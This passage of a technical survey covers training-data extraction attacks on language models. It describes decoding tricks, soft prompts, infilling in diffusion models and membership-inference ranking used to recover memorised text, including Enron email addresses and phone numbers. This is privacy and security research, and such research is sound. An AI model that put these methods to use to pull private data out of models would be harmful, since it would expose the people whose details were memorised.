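Most exposed suffixes stay exposed, and this group grows as the prefix gets longer. With 128-token prefixes, the document removes only about 3 to 4 per cent of them. Satvaty and colleagues conclude that context suppresses extraction more often than it enables it. For related documents, that conclusion fits the short prefixes best. With 128-token prefixes, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 gained more suffixes than they lost. With 32-token prefixes, Falcon lost seven suffixes and gained seven others, so its total stayed the same and an aggregate rate would not show the change.

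Most of the changes happened close to the threshold, but some were large. The probability of one Llama 3 suffix, standard wording from a business directory, fell from about 1 in 17 to practically zero when a question about factor analysis came first. A passage from Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" rose in probability from about 1 in 1.7 billion to 1 in 6,700 after a document that began with a question about words for people who love silence.

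Some of the examples are doubtful evidence of memorisation. In one "gained" case for Falcon, the suffix repeats sentences already in the prefix, so the model only had to copy them. The passages also came from the Pile rather than from each model's own training set, on the grounds that all three model families trained on similar web text. These problems affect the number of memorised suffixes, but not the finding that context changes a suffix's probability.

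Chat formatting had a much larger effect than the documents. Chat formats normally put a marker between the user's message and the model's reply. Putting that marker between prefix and suffix sharply lowered the scores for all three models, presumably because the training document had no such break. A low rate in a chat format is therefore weak evidence that the underlying model has memorised little.

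### Filling gaps in diffusion models

The prefix test assumes that a model generates text from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start with a sequence in which some or all tokens are masked, and fill in the masked positions over several steps, in any order. A tester can therefore supply text after a gap as well as before it.

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tested two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Both models' original training data is private, so the researchers trained them further for five passes over 10,000 sequences from the Pile and tried to extract those sequences. They trained each model in two separate ways, by updating all the weights and by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They then revealed 50 tokens of each 100-token passage and required the model to restore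 the other 50 exactly. The table shows the percentage of passages that each model restored in full, averaged over five training runs.

| Tokens revealed | LLaDA, all weights | LLaDA, LoRA | Dream, all weights | Dream, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 50 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Last 50 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| First 25 and last 25 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Middle 50 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
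| 50 at random positions | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Revealing both ends worked best in every column, at two to three and a half times the rate for the prefix alone, but all the rates are below 1 per cent and Dream's vary a lot between training runs. Counting individual tokens instead of whole passages would give much higher rates. With random positions revealed, the fully trained LLaDA restored 56 per cent of the missing tokens, because isolated gaps are easy to fill from their neighbours, but only 0.37 per cent of the passages.

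Text on both sides makes any gap easier to guess, whether or not the model has memorised the passage. Wang and Asokan controlled for this better by testing models before and after further training on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They masked only the email addresses or phone numbers and left the rest of each passage visible, much as it would be to someone with a redacted copy of the training data. LLaDA restored 1.4 per cent of the email addresses before training on the emails and 40.5 per cent afterwards, while its figure for phone numbers rose from 0.3 to 28.9 per cent. Dream went from 2.1 to 10.8 per cent on addresses and from 0.1 to 35.8 per cent on phone numbers.

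*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) earlier found, using only prefixes, that diffusion models leak less personal data than left-to-right models of similar size. Wang and Asokan got the same result with prefixes. Given everything up to the address, LLaDA produced 16.3 per cent of the addresses and Dream 2.9 per cent, compared with 35.9 per cent for Llama 2 7B after the same training. When LLaDA was also given the text after the address, it produced slightly more of the addresses than Llama 2 did with greedy decoding.

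A left-to-right model can also use the later text, though less directly. The researchers sampled 16 candidates for each address from Llama 2, appended the text that followed the address to each one, and kept the candidate that gave the lowest perplexity. This raised Llama 2's figure to 49.9 per cent, above LLaDA's 40.5 per cent. Prefix-only tests understate what diffusion models can reveal, but in this comparison the left-to-right model still revealed more email addresses.

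## The bag of tricks on GPT-Neo

Release reports and research papers measure extraction rates on different models and passages and define success differently, so their results are a poor guide to which decoding settings extract the most text. Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022) gave researchers a common test, in which all entrants tried to make the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo complete the same passages from its training set, the Pile. Four of the eight organisers had co-written the GPT-2 study.

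*Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* used the challenge's passages to compare about a dozen methods of generating candidate suffixes and choosing among them. The better methods recovered about half of the suffixes, compared with 37 per cent for the paper's main baseline. That baseline was weak, because plain greedy decoding recovers about 45 per cent.

### The challenge

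Each passage has a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The organisers provided 15,000 passages with their suffixes for developing methods, plus two sets of 1,000 for a validation round and the final test. Entrants submitted a list of guesses ranked by confidence, and could guess several times for one prefix or skip it. Scoring stopped at the 100th wrong guess, and the score was the share of the 1,000 suffixes found by then. Existing methods reached about 35 per cent. An entry had to finish within 24 hours on a fixed machine, and it could not query other models trained on the Pile, since larger models memorise more.

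Because of the limit on errors, an entrant needs to know which guesses are likely to be right. Suppose two methods each recover 450 of the 1,000 suffixes. If one puts 400 correct guesses among its first 500, it scores 40 per cent. If the other mixes right and wrong guesses evenly, it makes its 100th error after about 182 guesses, with 82 correct, and scores 8 per cent.

The organisers designed the passages to be "somewhat easy-to-extract". For every passage, some prefix length makes the model generate the suffix exactly. According to *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2023), the organisers took sequences of 150 tokens, prompted GPT-Neo with the first 100 and kept a sequence if greedy decoding produced the last 50. They then left the first 50 tokens out of the challenge. The contest therefore measures how many suffixes a tester can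 still extract with half of the original context, and a strong enough method should recover all of them.

Few of the suffixes are easy to guess without having seen them. In *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of prefixes to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI did not train on the Pile, and it completed 1.9 per cent of them.

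*Bag of Tricks* describes the passages as occurring only once in the training data, which would make them cases of k-eidetic memorisation with k = 1, but this is probably a misreading. The organisers promised only that each prefix has a single continuation in the Pile, and a prefix that appears a thousand times meets that condition if the same text always follows it. According to Al-Kaswan and colleagues, the organisers kept only sequences with at least five copies. The successful extractions printed in *Bag of Tricks* include the MIT licence and a standard Sun Microsystems copyright header, both common in public code. Results on these passages are therefore weak evidence about text that occurs once, which earlier tests found models rarely reproduce.

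### The procedure and its three metrics

The researchers behind *Bag of Tricks* split 20,000 passages into 19,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. For each test prefix they generated candidates, ranked them and kept the best one. Their starting point was top-k sampling with k = 10 at temperature 1, with the candidates ranked by perplexity. They then changed one part of this procedure at a time and measured three things:

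- The extraction rate, which the paper calls precision. Only the chosen candidate for each prefix counts.
- A score based on the challenge's limit of 100 errors, which the paper calls recall. If e is the number of correct guesses at the 100th error, the score is e / (e + 100). A score of 76.5 per cent means about 326 correct guesses.
- The Hamming distance, which is the number of positions, out of 50, where the candidate has a different token from the true suffix. The paper gives the average over the test set.

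Hamming distance gives partial credit, but it treats similar mistakes very differently. Swapping two neighbouring tokens gives a distance of 2, while inserting one extra token near the start moves every later token by one place, so nearly all of them count as wrong.

Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. In one failed extraction of the MIT licence from a code comment, the model put the comment marker after the word "OF" instead of before it. The wording of the licence was the same, but the output failed the exact-match test. In another case, the model correctly began a Creative Commons notice on a blog, then switched to different wording at the end of a sentence and never returned to the original. Several of the tricks are meant to prevent one or the other of these failures.

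### Why a middle temperature works best

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the extraction rate from 37.0 to 48.9 per cent. Varying the temperature during generation gave almost the same rate, 48.0 per cent.

This invented example shows why a temperature between 0 and 1 can be best. Suppose a suffix has 49 easy tokens, each with probability 0.95 and a single rival at 0.05, and one hard token with probability 0.45 and a single rival at 0.55. The table shows the chances that one sample gets all the easy tokens right, the hard token right, and the whole suffix right. The last column shows the chance that at least one of 20 samples is the true suffix.

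| Temperature | 49 easy tokens | Hard token | Whole suffix | At least once in 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.45 | 0.036 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.37 | over 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.997 | 0.34 | 0.34 | over 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the easy tokens cause most of the failures, because a 5 per cent chance of error at each of 49 positions adds up. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 nearly eliminates these errors and only slightly reduces the chance of the hard token. Below 0.4, the easy tokens are already almost certain, so lowering the temperature further mainly makes the hard token less likely. Greedy decoding always picks the hard token's rival, so it never produces the suffix.

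The best temperature here is about 0.42, but that depends on the numbers I chose. If the true token were the most probable one at every position, a lower temperature would always be better and greedy decoding would succeed every time. A real test set contains some passages like that and others where the true token is sometimes not the most probable, so the best temperature depends on the proportion of each. Low temperatures probably work better on the challenge's passages, since the organisers kept only those that greedy decoding could reproduce from a longer prompt.

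*Ethicist* (Zhang, Wen and Huang, 2023) reports real cases like the invented one on the same benchmark. With a trained prompt (explained below), greedy decoding extracted 58.7 per cent of the suffixes and nucleus sampling extracted 62.8 per cent, so some true tokens did not have the highest probability. In one correct suffix that the paper examines token by token, the lowest token probability was about 0.45.

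### Truncation, repetition and automatic tuning

Nucleus sampling worked best with p near 0.6, where it beat the baseline by 31 per cent, which implies an extraction rate of about 48.5 per cent. The invented suffix shows how higher and lower values can do worse. With p = 0.6, the sampler keeps only the true token at each easy position. At the hard position, the rival's 0.55 falls short of the threshold, so the sampler keeps both tokens. The whole suffix then has probability 0.45, higher than at any temperature in the table. With p = 0.5, the sampler drops the true token at the hard position and can never produce the suffix. With p = 0.99, it keeps both tokens everywhere, and the probability falls back to 0.036.

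Top-k sampling cannot adapt in this way. For the invented suffix, k = 1 is greedy decoding and k = 2 removes no tokens. On the real passages, which have many more rival tokens, a larger k gave more varied output and a lower extraction rate. Typical sampling, like nucleus sampling, did best at a middle setting. With a threshold of 0.6, it would treat the invented suffix exactly as nucleus sampling does.

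The repetition penalty was mostly useless. It divides the logit of any token that has already appeared by a number r before the softmax, so r above 1 discourages repetition and r below 1 encourages it. The rate was 37.3 per cent at r = 1.1, about the same as the baseline, and fell to 34.7 per cent at r = 1.5. Encouraging repetition with r = 0.9 cut it to 19.8 per cent. Licences, addresses and lists often repeat words, and a tester who wants the exact text needs those repetitions.

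The researchers also tried setting everything at once. When they combined good individual values by hand (k = 5, top-p 0.6, typical sampling at 0.6, temperature 0.4 and no repetition penalty), the rate was 48.8 per cent, no better than temperature 0.3 alone. They then let an evolutionary search algorithm try up to 1,000 combinations. It reached 49.4 per cent with these settings:

| Setting | Range searched | Value found |
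| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-k | 1 to 50 | 24 |
| Top-p | 0.1 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Typical sampling threshold | 0.1 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Temperature | 0.1 to 5 | 0.58 |
| Repetition penalty | 0.8 to 1.3 | 1.04 |

Each of the first four values is looser than the one chosen by hand. This would make sense if temperature and truncation have similar effects, since a sampler that combines several such settings can apply each less strongly. Several other combinations performed equally well, so there is no reason to prefer these exact values.

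### Searching ahead and averaging over contexts

Beam search with a width of 2 extracted 50.6 per cent of the suffixes. Wider beams extracted little more (51.3 per cent at a width of 5 and 51.1 per cent at 7), but memory use rose from about 12 gigabytes at a width of 2 to 21.5 at 7. The researchers therefore recommend no more than two beams.

A beam width of 2 is enough for many suffixes with a single hard token. Suppose the hard token in the invented suffix comes first, and that after the wrong choice the model gives each later token a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.95. The wrong text starts ahead by 0.55 to 0.45, but the beam keeps both texts, and the true one overtakes after four more tokens. By the end, the true suffix has a probability of 0.036 and the wrong one 0.003.

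Look-ahead uses the same idea for one token at a time. Before choosing a token, the model checks how well the next one would follow from it:

P(x | y, context) = P(y | x, context) P(x | context) / Σ P(y | x′, context) P(x′ | context)

Here x is the current token, y is the token after it, and the sum runs over the possible current tokens x′. In the earlier example, X has probability 0.6 and Y has 0.4. If the same token follows X with probability 0.5 and Y with probability 0.9, the formula gives Y a probability of 0.36 / (0.30 + 0.36), or 0.55, so Y moves ahead of X. GPT-Neo has more than 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the researchers considered only the most probable 10, 20 or 30. The extraction rates were 33.1, 35.5 and 36.7 per cent respectively, against a baseline for this experiment of 19.5 per cent, not 37.0. Considering more tokens also took more computation.

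The researchers rated one trick most highly, which was to average the model's predictions over slightly different contexts. Developers usually pack training text into blocks of fixed length, so a block can start or end in the middle of a sentence, and the tester doesn't know where the passage began when the model saw it in training. At each step, the researchers ran the model on the full context and on three shorter versions, with the first one, two or three tokens removed. They then averaged the four sets of probabilities, weighting each shorter context 0.9 times as much as the one before.

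For example, suppose the true token has probability 0.45 with the full context and 0.60, 0.58 and 0.62 with the shorter ones. Its weighted average is 0.56, higher than any other token's. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of a small error in one context, which matters because one wrong token often makes everything after it wrong. Averaging reached 47.4 per cent, again from a baseline of 19.5. A variant that gives five points to the most probable token in each context, four to the next and so on reached 46.7 per cent.

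Position shifting also tries to recreate the conditions of training. GPT-Neo receives a code for each token's position in the block, so a passage from the middle of a training block gets different codes when it is used as a prompt starting at position zero. The researchers tried a range of starting positions and used the one that gave the prefix the lowest perplexity. This reduced the average number of wrong tokens from 26.9 to 21.2, but the share of completely correct suffixes fell from 19.5 to 16.4 per cent.

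### Ranking the candidates

The true suffix did not always have the lowest perplexity among the 100 candidates, so the researchers tried other ways to choose. The results, from a baseline of 37.0 per cent, were mostly disappointing:

| Ranking rule | Extraction rate (%) | Correct before the 100th error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity (baseline) | 37.0 | 326 |
| Perplexity divided by zlib length | 37.1 | 317 |
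| Perplexity multiplied by zlib length | 37.1 | 322 |
| Product of token scores | 36.6 | 66 |
| Ignoring unusual tokens | 37.1 | 308 |
| Rewarding confident tokens | 40.6 | 341 |

I calculated the last column from the paper's recall scores. Dividing by the zlib length worked well on GPT-2's free output, where the main problem was repetitive text. It has less to correct here because all the candidates continue the same prefix.

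The product rule should have matched the baseline. Every suffix has 50 tokens, so ranking the candidates for a prefix by the product of their token probabilities gives the same order as ranking them by perplexity. But the formula in the paper multiplies the logarithms of the probabilities, which can change the order. This may be why the product rule's recall score dropped sharply.

One trick ignores tokens whose log-probability is more than three standard deviations from the average. This is meant to keep one surprising word, such as a rare surname, from counting against an otherwise predictable suffix. The trick made almost no difference to the extraction rate.

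The only rule with a noticeable gain favours candidates with many confident tokens. It takes each candidate's perplexity, subtracts 0.1 for every token with a probability above 0.9 and a clear lead over the alternatives, and selects the candidate with the lowest score. For example, a candidate with a perplexity of 1.2 and 25 confident tokens scores −1.3, while one with a perplexity of 1.3 and 30 confident tokens scores −1.7 and is selected despite its higher perplexity. Memorised text usually has a perplexity close to 1, so the rule mostly counts confident tokens. The improvement may not be reliable, as *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* later found no gain from this rule over plain likelihood.

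The researchers conclude that generation affects the extraction rate more than ranking does. Their results support this, but better ranking could still raise the rate. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge*, generated 100 candidates per prefix. The true suffix was among them for 66.9 per cent of prefixes, but the candidate with the highest probability under the model was correct for only 49.8 per cent. Perfect ranking would have added about 17 percentage points without generating more candidates.

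### Combining tricks and using a larger model

Combining the tricks did not help. The four pairs that the researchers tested all scored within half a point of each other:

| Combination | Together (%) | Separately (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context averaging and beam width 2 | 46.7 | 47.4 and 50.6 |
| Automatic tuning and beam width 2 | 46.4 | 49.4 and 50.6 |
| Context averaging and automatic tuning | 46.5 | 47.4 and 49.4 |
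| Context averaging and confidence ranking | 46.8 | 47.4 and 40.6 |

In every row, the combination did worse than the better of its two parts. Most of the tricks help by steering the output towards text to which the model assigns a high probability. Once one trick has removed most of the errors at easy tokens, a second has few left to fix. It may even do harm by removing a true token that the model did not rank first. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits the invented example, where a temperature of 0.1 does worse than 0.4.

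Switching to the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo had a larger effect. Context averaging with confidence ranking extracted 54.8 per cent of the suffixes from this model and 46.8 per cent from the smaller one. Without the tricks, the rates were 33.5 per cent for the larger model and 19.5 per cent for the smaller. This agrees with the earlier finding that larger models memorise more. These figures probably underestimate the difference, because the organisers chose passages that the smaller model could reproduce.

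### How much the tricks really add

The paper's relative gains are hard to compare because they are measured from two baselines. *Bag of Tricks* reports a 143 per cent improvement for context averaging, from 19.5 to 47.4 per cent, and calls it significantly more useful than the others. But temperature 0.3, automatic tuning and beam search all reached higher final rates.

| Method | Baseline (%) | Result (%) | Relative gain (%) | Correct before the 100th error |
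| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 0.3 | 37.0 | 48.9 | 32 | 324 |
| Automatic tuning | 37.0 | 49.4 | 34 | 327 |
| Beam width 2 | 37.0 | 50.6 | 37 | 320 |
| Context averaging | 19.5 | 47.4 | 143 | 346 |
| Look-ahead, 30 tokens | 19.5 | 36.7 | 88 | 270 |
| Position shifting | 19.5 | 16.4 | −16 | 64 |

The paper labels both starting points simply as the baseline. One possible reason for the gap is a different number of candidates per prefix. In a small test on 100 prefixes, Al-Kaswan and colleagues found the true suffix for 28 per cent with one candidate and 58 per cent with ten.

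Greedy decoding is a better point of comparison than either baseline. Ozdayi and colleagues measured it at 45.0 per cent on the same benchmark and model, averaged over five random test sets of 1,000 passages. Compared with that, temperature 0.3 adds about 4 points, beam search about 6, and context averaging about 2. The comparison is rough because the test passages differ, but it suggests that most of the reported gains come from replacing a baseline that was too random. It also casts doubt on the beam search results. The bag of tricks paper reports 37.0 per cent for a beam width of 1, which is normally the same as greedy decoding. That figure is probably the sampled baseline, so the jump of nearly 14 points between widths 1 and 2 is mostly an artefact.

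Lowering the temperature raised the total number of correct suffixes from 370 to 489, but the number found before the 100th error, shown in the table's last column, stayed at about 325. The extra correct suffixes were ranked low, among wrong answers. An auditor who knows the true suffixes can count all of them, but someone without the training data would not know which ones to trust. For their challenge entry, Al-Kaswan and colleagues trained a classifier to rank the guesses most likely to be correct first. Their entry found 405 suffixes before the 100th error, compared with 301 for the challenge's baseline, even though its overall extraction rate was no higher than those in *Bag of Tricks*.

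Small differences in these tables mean little. With 1,000 test passages and an extraction rate near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 3 points either way. The researchers ran the sampler five times on the same passages for some of the tricks, but this does not reduce the part of the error that comes from the choice of passages. Comparisons between two methods can be more precise if both use the same passages. For example, if temperature 0.3 and automatic tuning gave different results on 60 of the 1,000 passages, the margin for their difference would be about 1.5 points. The observed difference is only 0.5 points, so even then there would be no reason to prefer either one. The gain of 11.9 points from lowering the temperature is much too large to be chance.

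The comparisons are more useful than the absolute rates. The organisers filtered the passages for ease of extraction, so a rate of 50 per cent does not mean that a tester could extract half of the Pile, or half of the private data in it. The model can also reproduce the suffixes it missed when the prompt is longer, so a miss does not mean that it failed to memorise the suffix.

### Trained prompts

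Two groups recovered more of the remaining suffixes by changing the prompt instead of the decoding. They placed a soft prompt before each prefix. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that the model processes like tokens, though the vectors need not correspond to words. The groups adjusted the vectors on passages with known suffixes until the model completed those passages better, and left the model's weights unchanged.

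Ozdayi and colleagues raised the extraction rate from 45.0 to 54.3 per cent with a 100-token soft prompt and greedy decoding. A 150-token soft prompt with a beam width of 20 reached 61.4 per cent. The gain was larger for shorter prefixes, so the method is most useful to a tester who knows little of the original text.

Zhang and colleagues went further and trained their soft prompt with extra weight on the five least probable tokens in each suffix. Ordinary training improves the average probability of a suffix, which can leave one token so improbable that sampling rarely produces it. They also used a ranking rule that also counted how often each candidate appeared. Together, these changes raised the rate to 62.8 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for ordinary sampling and perplexity ranking. In one of their examples, counting identified the true suffix because it appeared in 74 of 100 samples,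 even though a wrong suffix had a lower perplexity.

Training a prompt requires much more access than using the decoding tricks. The tester must be able to run training calculations through the model's weights and must already have thousands of passages from its training data (14,000 in one study and 12,600 in the other). This is realistic for a developer auditing its own model and for models trained on public data, but not for someone who can only send text to a commercial service. Even with their trained prompt, Zhang and colleagues failed to extract the true suffix in any of 100 samples per prefix for 31 per cent of the prefixes.

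## Ranking candidates with membership tests

When Al-Kaswan and colleagues generated 100 candidates per prefix with GPT-Neo, the true suffix was among them for about two thirds of the prefixes, but ranking by probability put it first for only half. Membership inference might close this gap. The true suffix was in the training data and the other candidates usually were not, so a score that separates training text from new text should rank the true suffix first.

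Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) tested this idea in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. For each of 1,000 challenge passages, they generated 20 candidate suffixes from the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with each of six sampling methods from the bag of tricks, then ranked the candidates by eleven scores. Ranking by the best scores put the true suffix first hardly more often than ranking by plain likelihood. Some scores were more useful for the separate task of deciding whether the top candidate was correct.

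### The scores

Likelihood is the baseline. It is the average log-probability of the n suffix tokens given the prefix p, so it ranks candidates in the same order as perplexity:

LL(s | p) = (1/n) Σ ln P(sₜ | p, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

Min-K%, from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), averages only the least probable tokens. Al Sahili and colleagues used the lowest 20 per cent, which is ten tokens of a 50-token suffix:

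Min-K%(s | p) = average of ln P(sₜ | p, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) over the k% of tokens with the lowest probability

New text usually contains a few words that the model did not expect, and memorised text contains fewer of them.

*ReCaLL* (2024) compares the probability of a passage x on its own with its probability after an unrelated text q that was not in the training data:

ReCaLL(x) = LL(x | q) / LL(x)

According to *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024), the unrelated text should lower the likelihood of training passages more than that of new ones. For example, a training passage's log-likelihood might fall from −1.0 to −1.2, a ratio of 1.2, while a new passage's falls from −2.0 to −2.1, a ratio of 1.05.

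Al Sahili and colleagues added a version for suffixes, S-ReCaLL, which measures how much the true prefix helps:

S-ReCaLL(s | p) = LL(s) / LL(s | p)

(The formula printed in the paper has the fraction upside down, but the paper's written description matches this version.) Suppose two suffixes both have an average log-probability of −0.1 after the prefix. Without the prefix, one has −3.0 and the other, a stock phrase, has −0.6. Their scores are 30 and 6. The stock phrase would be fairly probable anywhere, so its high probability after this prefix is weaker evidence of memorisation.

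Four more scores came from earlier work: zlib, lowercase, the reward for confident tokens and the rule that ignores unusual tokens. The other three are variants. Min-K%++ standardises each token's log-probability against the rest of the vocabulary. SURP averages the log-probabilities of tokens that the model gave a low probability at positions where it was confident. Con-ReCaLL extends ReCaLL by also conditioning on text known to be in the training data.

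### Ranking barely matters and model size does

With the automatically tuned sampling settings, likelihood picked the true suffix for 50.8 per cent of prefixes, S-ReCaLL for 50.9 and Min-K% for 51.0. Min-K% therefore beat the likelihood baseline by two passages in 1,000. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, S-ReCaLL scored 49.2 per cent and likelihood 49.0. Lowercase did clearly worse on both sets.

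Generating more candidates helped a little when they were ranked by likelihood. The rate rose from 45.0 per cent with one candidate to 49.7 with five, 50.8 with 20 and 51.1 with 100. With the lowercase score, the rate fell from 45.5 per cent with five candidates to 42.3 with 100, because each extra candidate is another that a poor score can wrongly rank first.

The differences are small partly because most of the scores use the same token probabilities. In a suffix with 40 tokens at probability 0.995 and ten at 0.7, the ten less probable tokens account for about 95 per cent of the total log-probability, so averaging only those, as Min-K% does, will usually rank candidates in the same order as averaging all 50. S-ReCaLL adds information from outside the prefix, but candidates for the same prefix often share most of their wording, so that information may not distinguish them. There may also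 have been little room for improvement, because ranking cannot recover a suffix that the model never generated, and the researchers did not report how often the true suffix was among the 20 candidates.

Changing the model made a much larger difference. The table also includes Pythia, a later family of models trained on the Pile.

| Parameters | Model family | Likelihood (%) | Lead of the best score (points) |
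| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | GPT-Neo | 19.8 | 0.4 |
| 410 million | Pythia | 29.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.3 billion | GPT-Neo | 50.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.4 billion | Pythia | 48.9 | 0.3 |
| 2.7 billion | GPT-Neo | 58.7 | 0.1 |
| 2.8 billion | Pythia | 56.0 | 0.3 |
| 6 billion | GPT-J | 70.6 | 0.2 |
| 6.9 billion | Pythia | 62.5 | 0 |

The best score differs from model to model, which suggests that its small lead is mostly chance.

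There is some evidence that a better score helps with freely generated text. *AttenMIA* (2026) trains a classifier on a model's attention patterns, the internal weights that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. The researchers gave GPT-2 the same kind of web prompts as Carlini and colleagues and measured how closely each continuation matched the rest of the page. The classifier's score correlated with this overlap at 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the best older score, which was based on zlib. However, they used only the 1,000 best and 1,000 worst matches, which probably inflates the correlations. Overlap is also imperfect evidence of memorisation. One of the two successes they print is an alphabetical list of countries, which a model could continue without having memorised the page.

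### Deciding whether the top candidate is real

Even with the best ranking, about half of the chosen suffixes are wrong. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) points out that extraction needs an additional way to check whether the output is valid. Al Sahili and colleagues therefore took the most likely candidate for each of the 1,000 prefixes and tested how well each score separated correct candidates from incorrect ones.

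One of the two main measures was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct suffix scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. For example, if three correct suffixes score 9, 8 and 4 and two wrong ones score 7 and 3, the correct suffix scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83 per cent.

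The true-positive rate at 5 per cent false positives is the share of correct suffixes that pass at a single threshold, set strictly enough that only 5 per cent of wrong suffixes pass.

| Score | Ranking: extraction rate (%) | Confirmation: AUROC (%) | Correct suffixes accepted at 5% false positives (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-ReCaLL | 50.9 | 87.9 | 40.9 |
| Min-K% | 51.0 | 83.9 | 38.3 |
| Confident tokens | 50.4 | 82.8 | 36.8 |
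| Likelihood | 50.8 | 82.6 | 37.2 |
| zlib | 50.1 | 82.2 | 36.6 |
| SURP | 49.1 | 81.7 | 37.4 |
| Ignoring unusual tokens | 49.0 | 79.6 | 25.6 |
| ReCaLL | 50.8 | 68.8 | 16.5 |
| Lowercase | 43.7 | 68.7 | 17.0 |
| Con-ReCaLL | 50.4 | 67.6 | 15.9 |
| Min-K%++ | 47.3 | 55.7 | 6.5 |

The scores differ more here because confirmation compares suffixes across prefixes. Some suffixes are predictable in almost any context, and S-ReCaLL can correct for that. ReCaLL is as good as likelihood at ranking but poor at confirmation, probably because it scores the prefix and suffix together. The prefix is real training text whether or not the suffix is correct, so including it makes correct and incorrect suffixes harder to tell apart. Applying likelihood to the whole passage lowered its AUROC from 82.6 to 70.0 per cent.

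S-ReCaLL leads likelihood by five AUROC points, but its advantage at the strict threshold is small. Of the top 1,000 candidates, about 508 are correct and 492 wrong, so a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate accepts about 25 wrong ones. At that rate, S-ReCaLL accepts about 208 correct suffixes and likelihood about 189, and nearly nine in ten suffixes accepted by either method are correct. The gap is larger if the tester wants to keep 95 per cent of the correct suffixes. S-ReCaLL then accepts about 207 wrong ones and likelihood about 257.

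These proportions depend on the challenge's easy passages. If only 50 of 1,000 top candidates were correct and the scores separated correct from wrong suffixes equally well, S-ReCaLL would accept about 20 correct suffixes and 48 wrong ones at the strict threshold.

The scores use information from the model. On the 15,000-passage set, a classifier that saw only the words of each passage reached an AUROC of 64.2 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for S-ReCaLL. Combining all the scores in one trained classifier raised AUROC from 87.3 to 91.3 per cent on a held-out part of the data. However, training it requires many extractions labelled as correct or wrong, which an outsider rarely has.

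Confirmation is also easier than ordinary membership inference, because every correct suffix is one that the model has just reproduced exactly. Most training passages are not memorised word for word, so they look much like new text. *ReCaLL* reports that, for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, likelihood had a membership-inference AUROC of 50.0 per cent on web pages from the Pile and 69.5 per cent on code.

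### Phone numbers in fine-tuned models

Al Sahili and colleagues also tested models they had fine-tuned (trained further) themselves, so they knew how often each passage occurred in the training data. They used the Enron emails, with 14,500 ordinary messages as background and 2,000 target passages that each contained a phone number. Half of the targets occurred once and the rest two to five times. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B with LoRA for three passes, prompted them with the text before each number and decoded greedily.

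| Phone numbers recovered (%) | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5 | 37.6 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8 | 60.8 | 87.6 | 90.0 | 94.4 |

Each group above one copy has 250 passages, so Llama's small drop between three and four copies is within the margin of error. Training made three passes over the data, so a number with one copy still came up three times.

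The rates for single copies are high, but some of these phone numbers may have been recoverable before fine-tuning. The Enron emails have long been public, so either model may already have trained on them, and colleagues at one company often share the first digits of their phone numbers, which makes them easier to guess. The researchers did not report a rate for the original models. Wang and Asokan measured rates before and after fine-tuning in their own experiments with Enron emails. They found very low rates for phone numbers before fine-tuning, which makes it more likely that fine-tuning caused most of the effect here too.

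Likelihood was again hard to beat for confirming the numbers, with an AUROC of 90.6 per cent on Llama and 91.3 per cent on Qwen. S-ReCaLL scored slightly higher on Qwen (92.7 per cent) but lower on Llama (87.1 per cent).

### Using the membership signal during generation

Ranking and confirmation only work on text the model has already produced, and a model may be very unlikely to produce text whose membership is easy to infer. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known membership tests on a 140-million-parameter model, using 128 other models for comparison. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest, 713 were in the training data. It would take about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of extracting even the easiest of those once.

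Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, therefore applied the membership test during generation. Their method, membership decoding, targets passages where greedy decoding gets only a few tokens wrong. They count the tokens in the true suffix that the model does not rank first, given all the true text before them. Greedy decoding extracts the suffix if the count is zero, and would need only a single correction if it is one.

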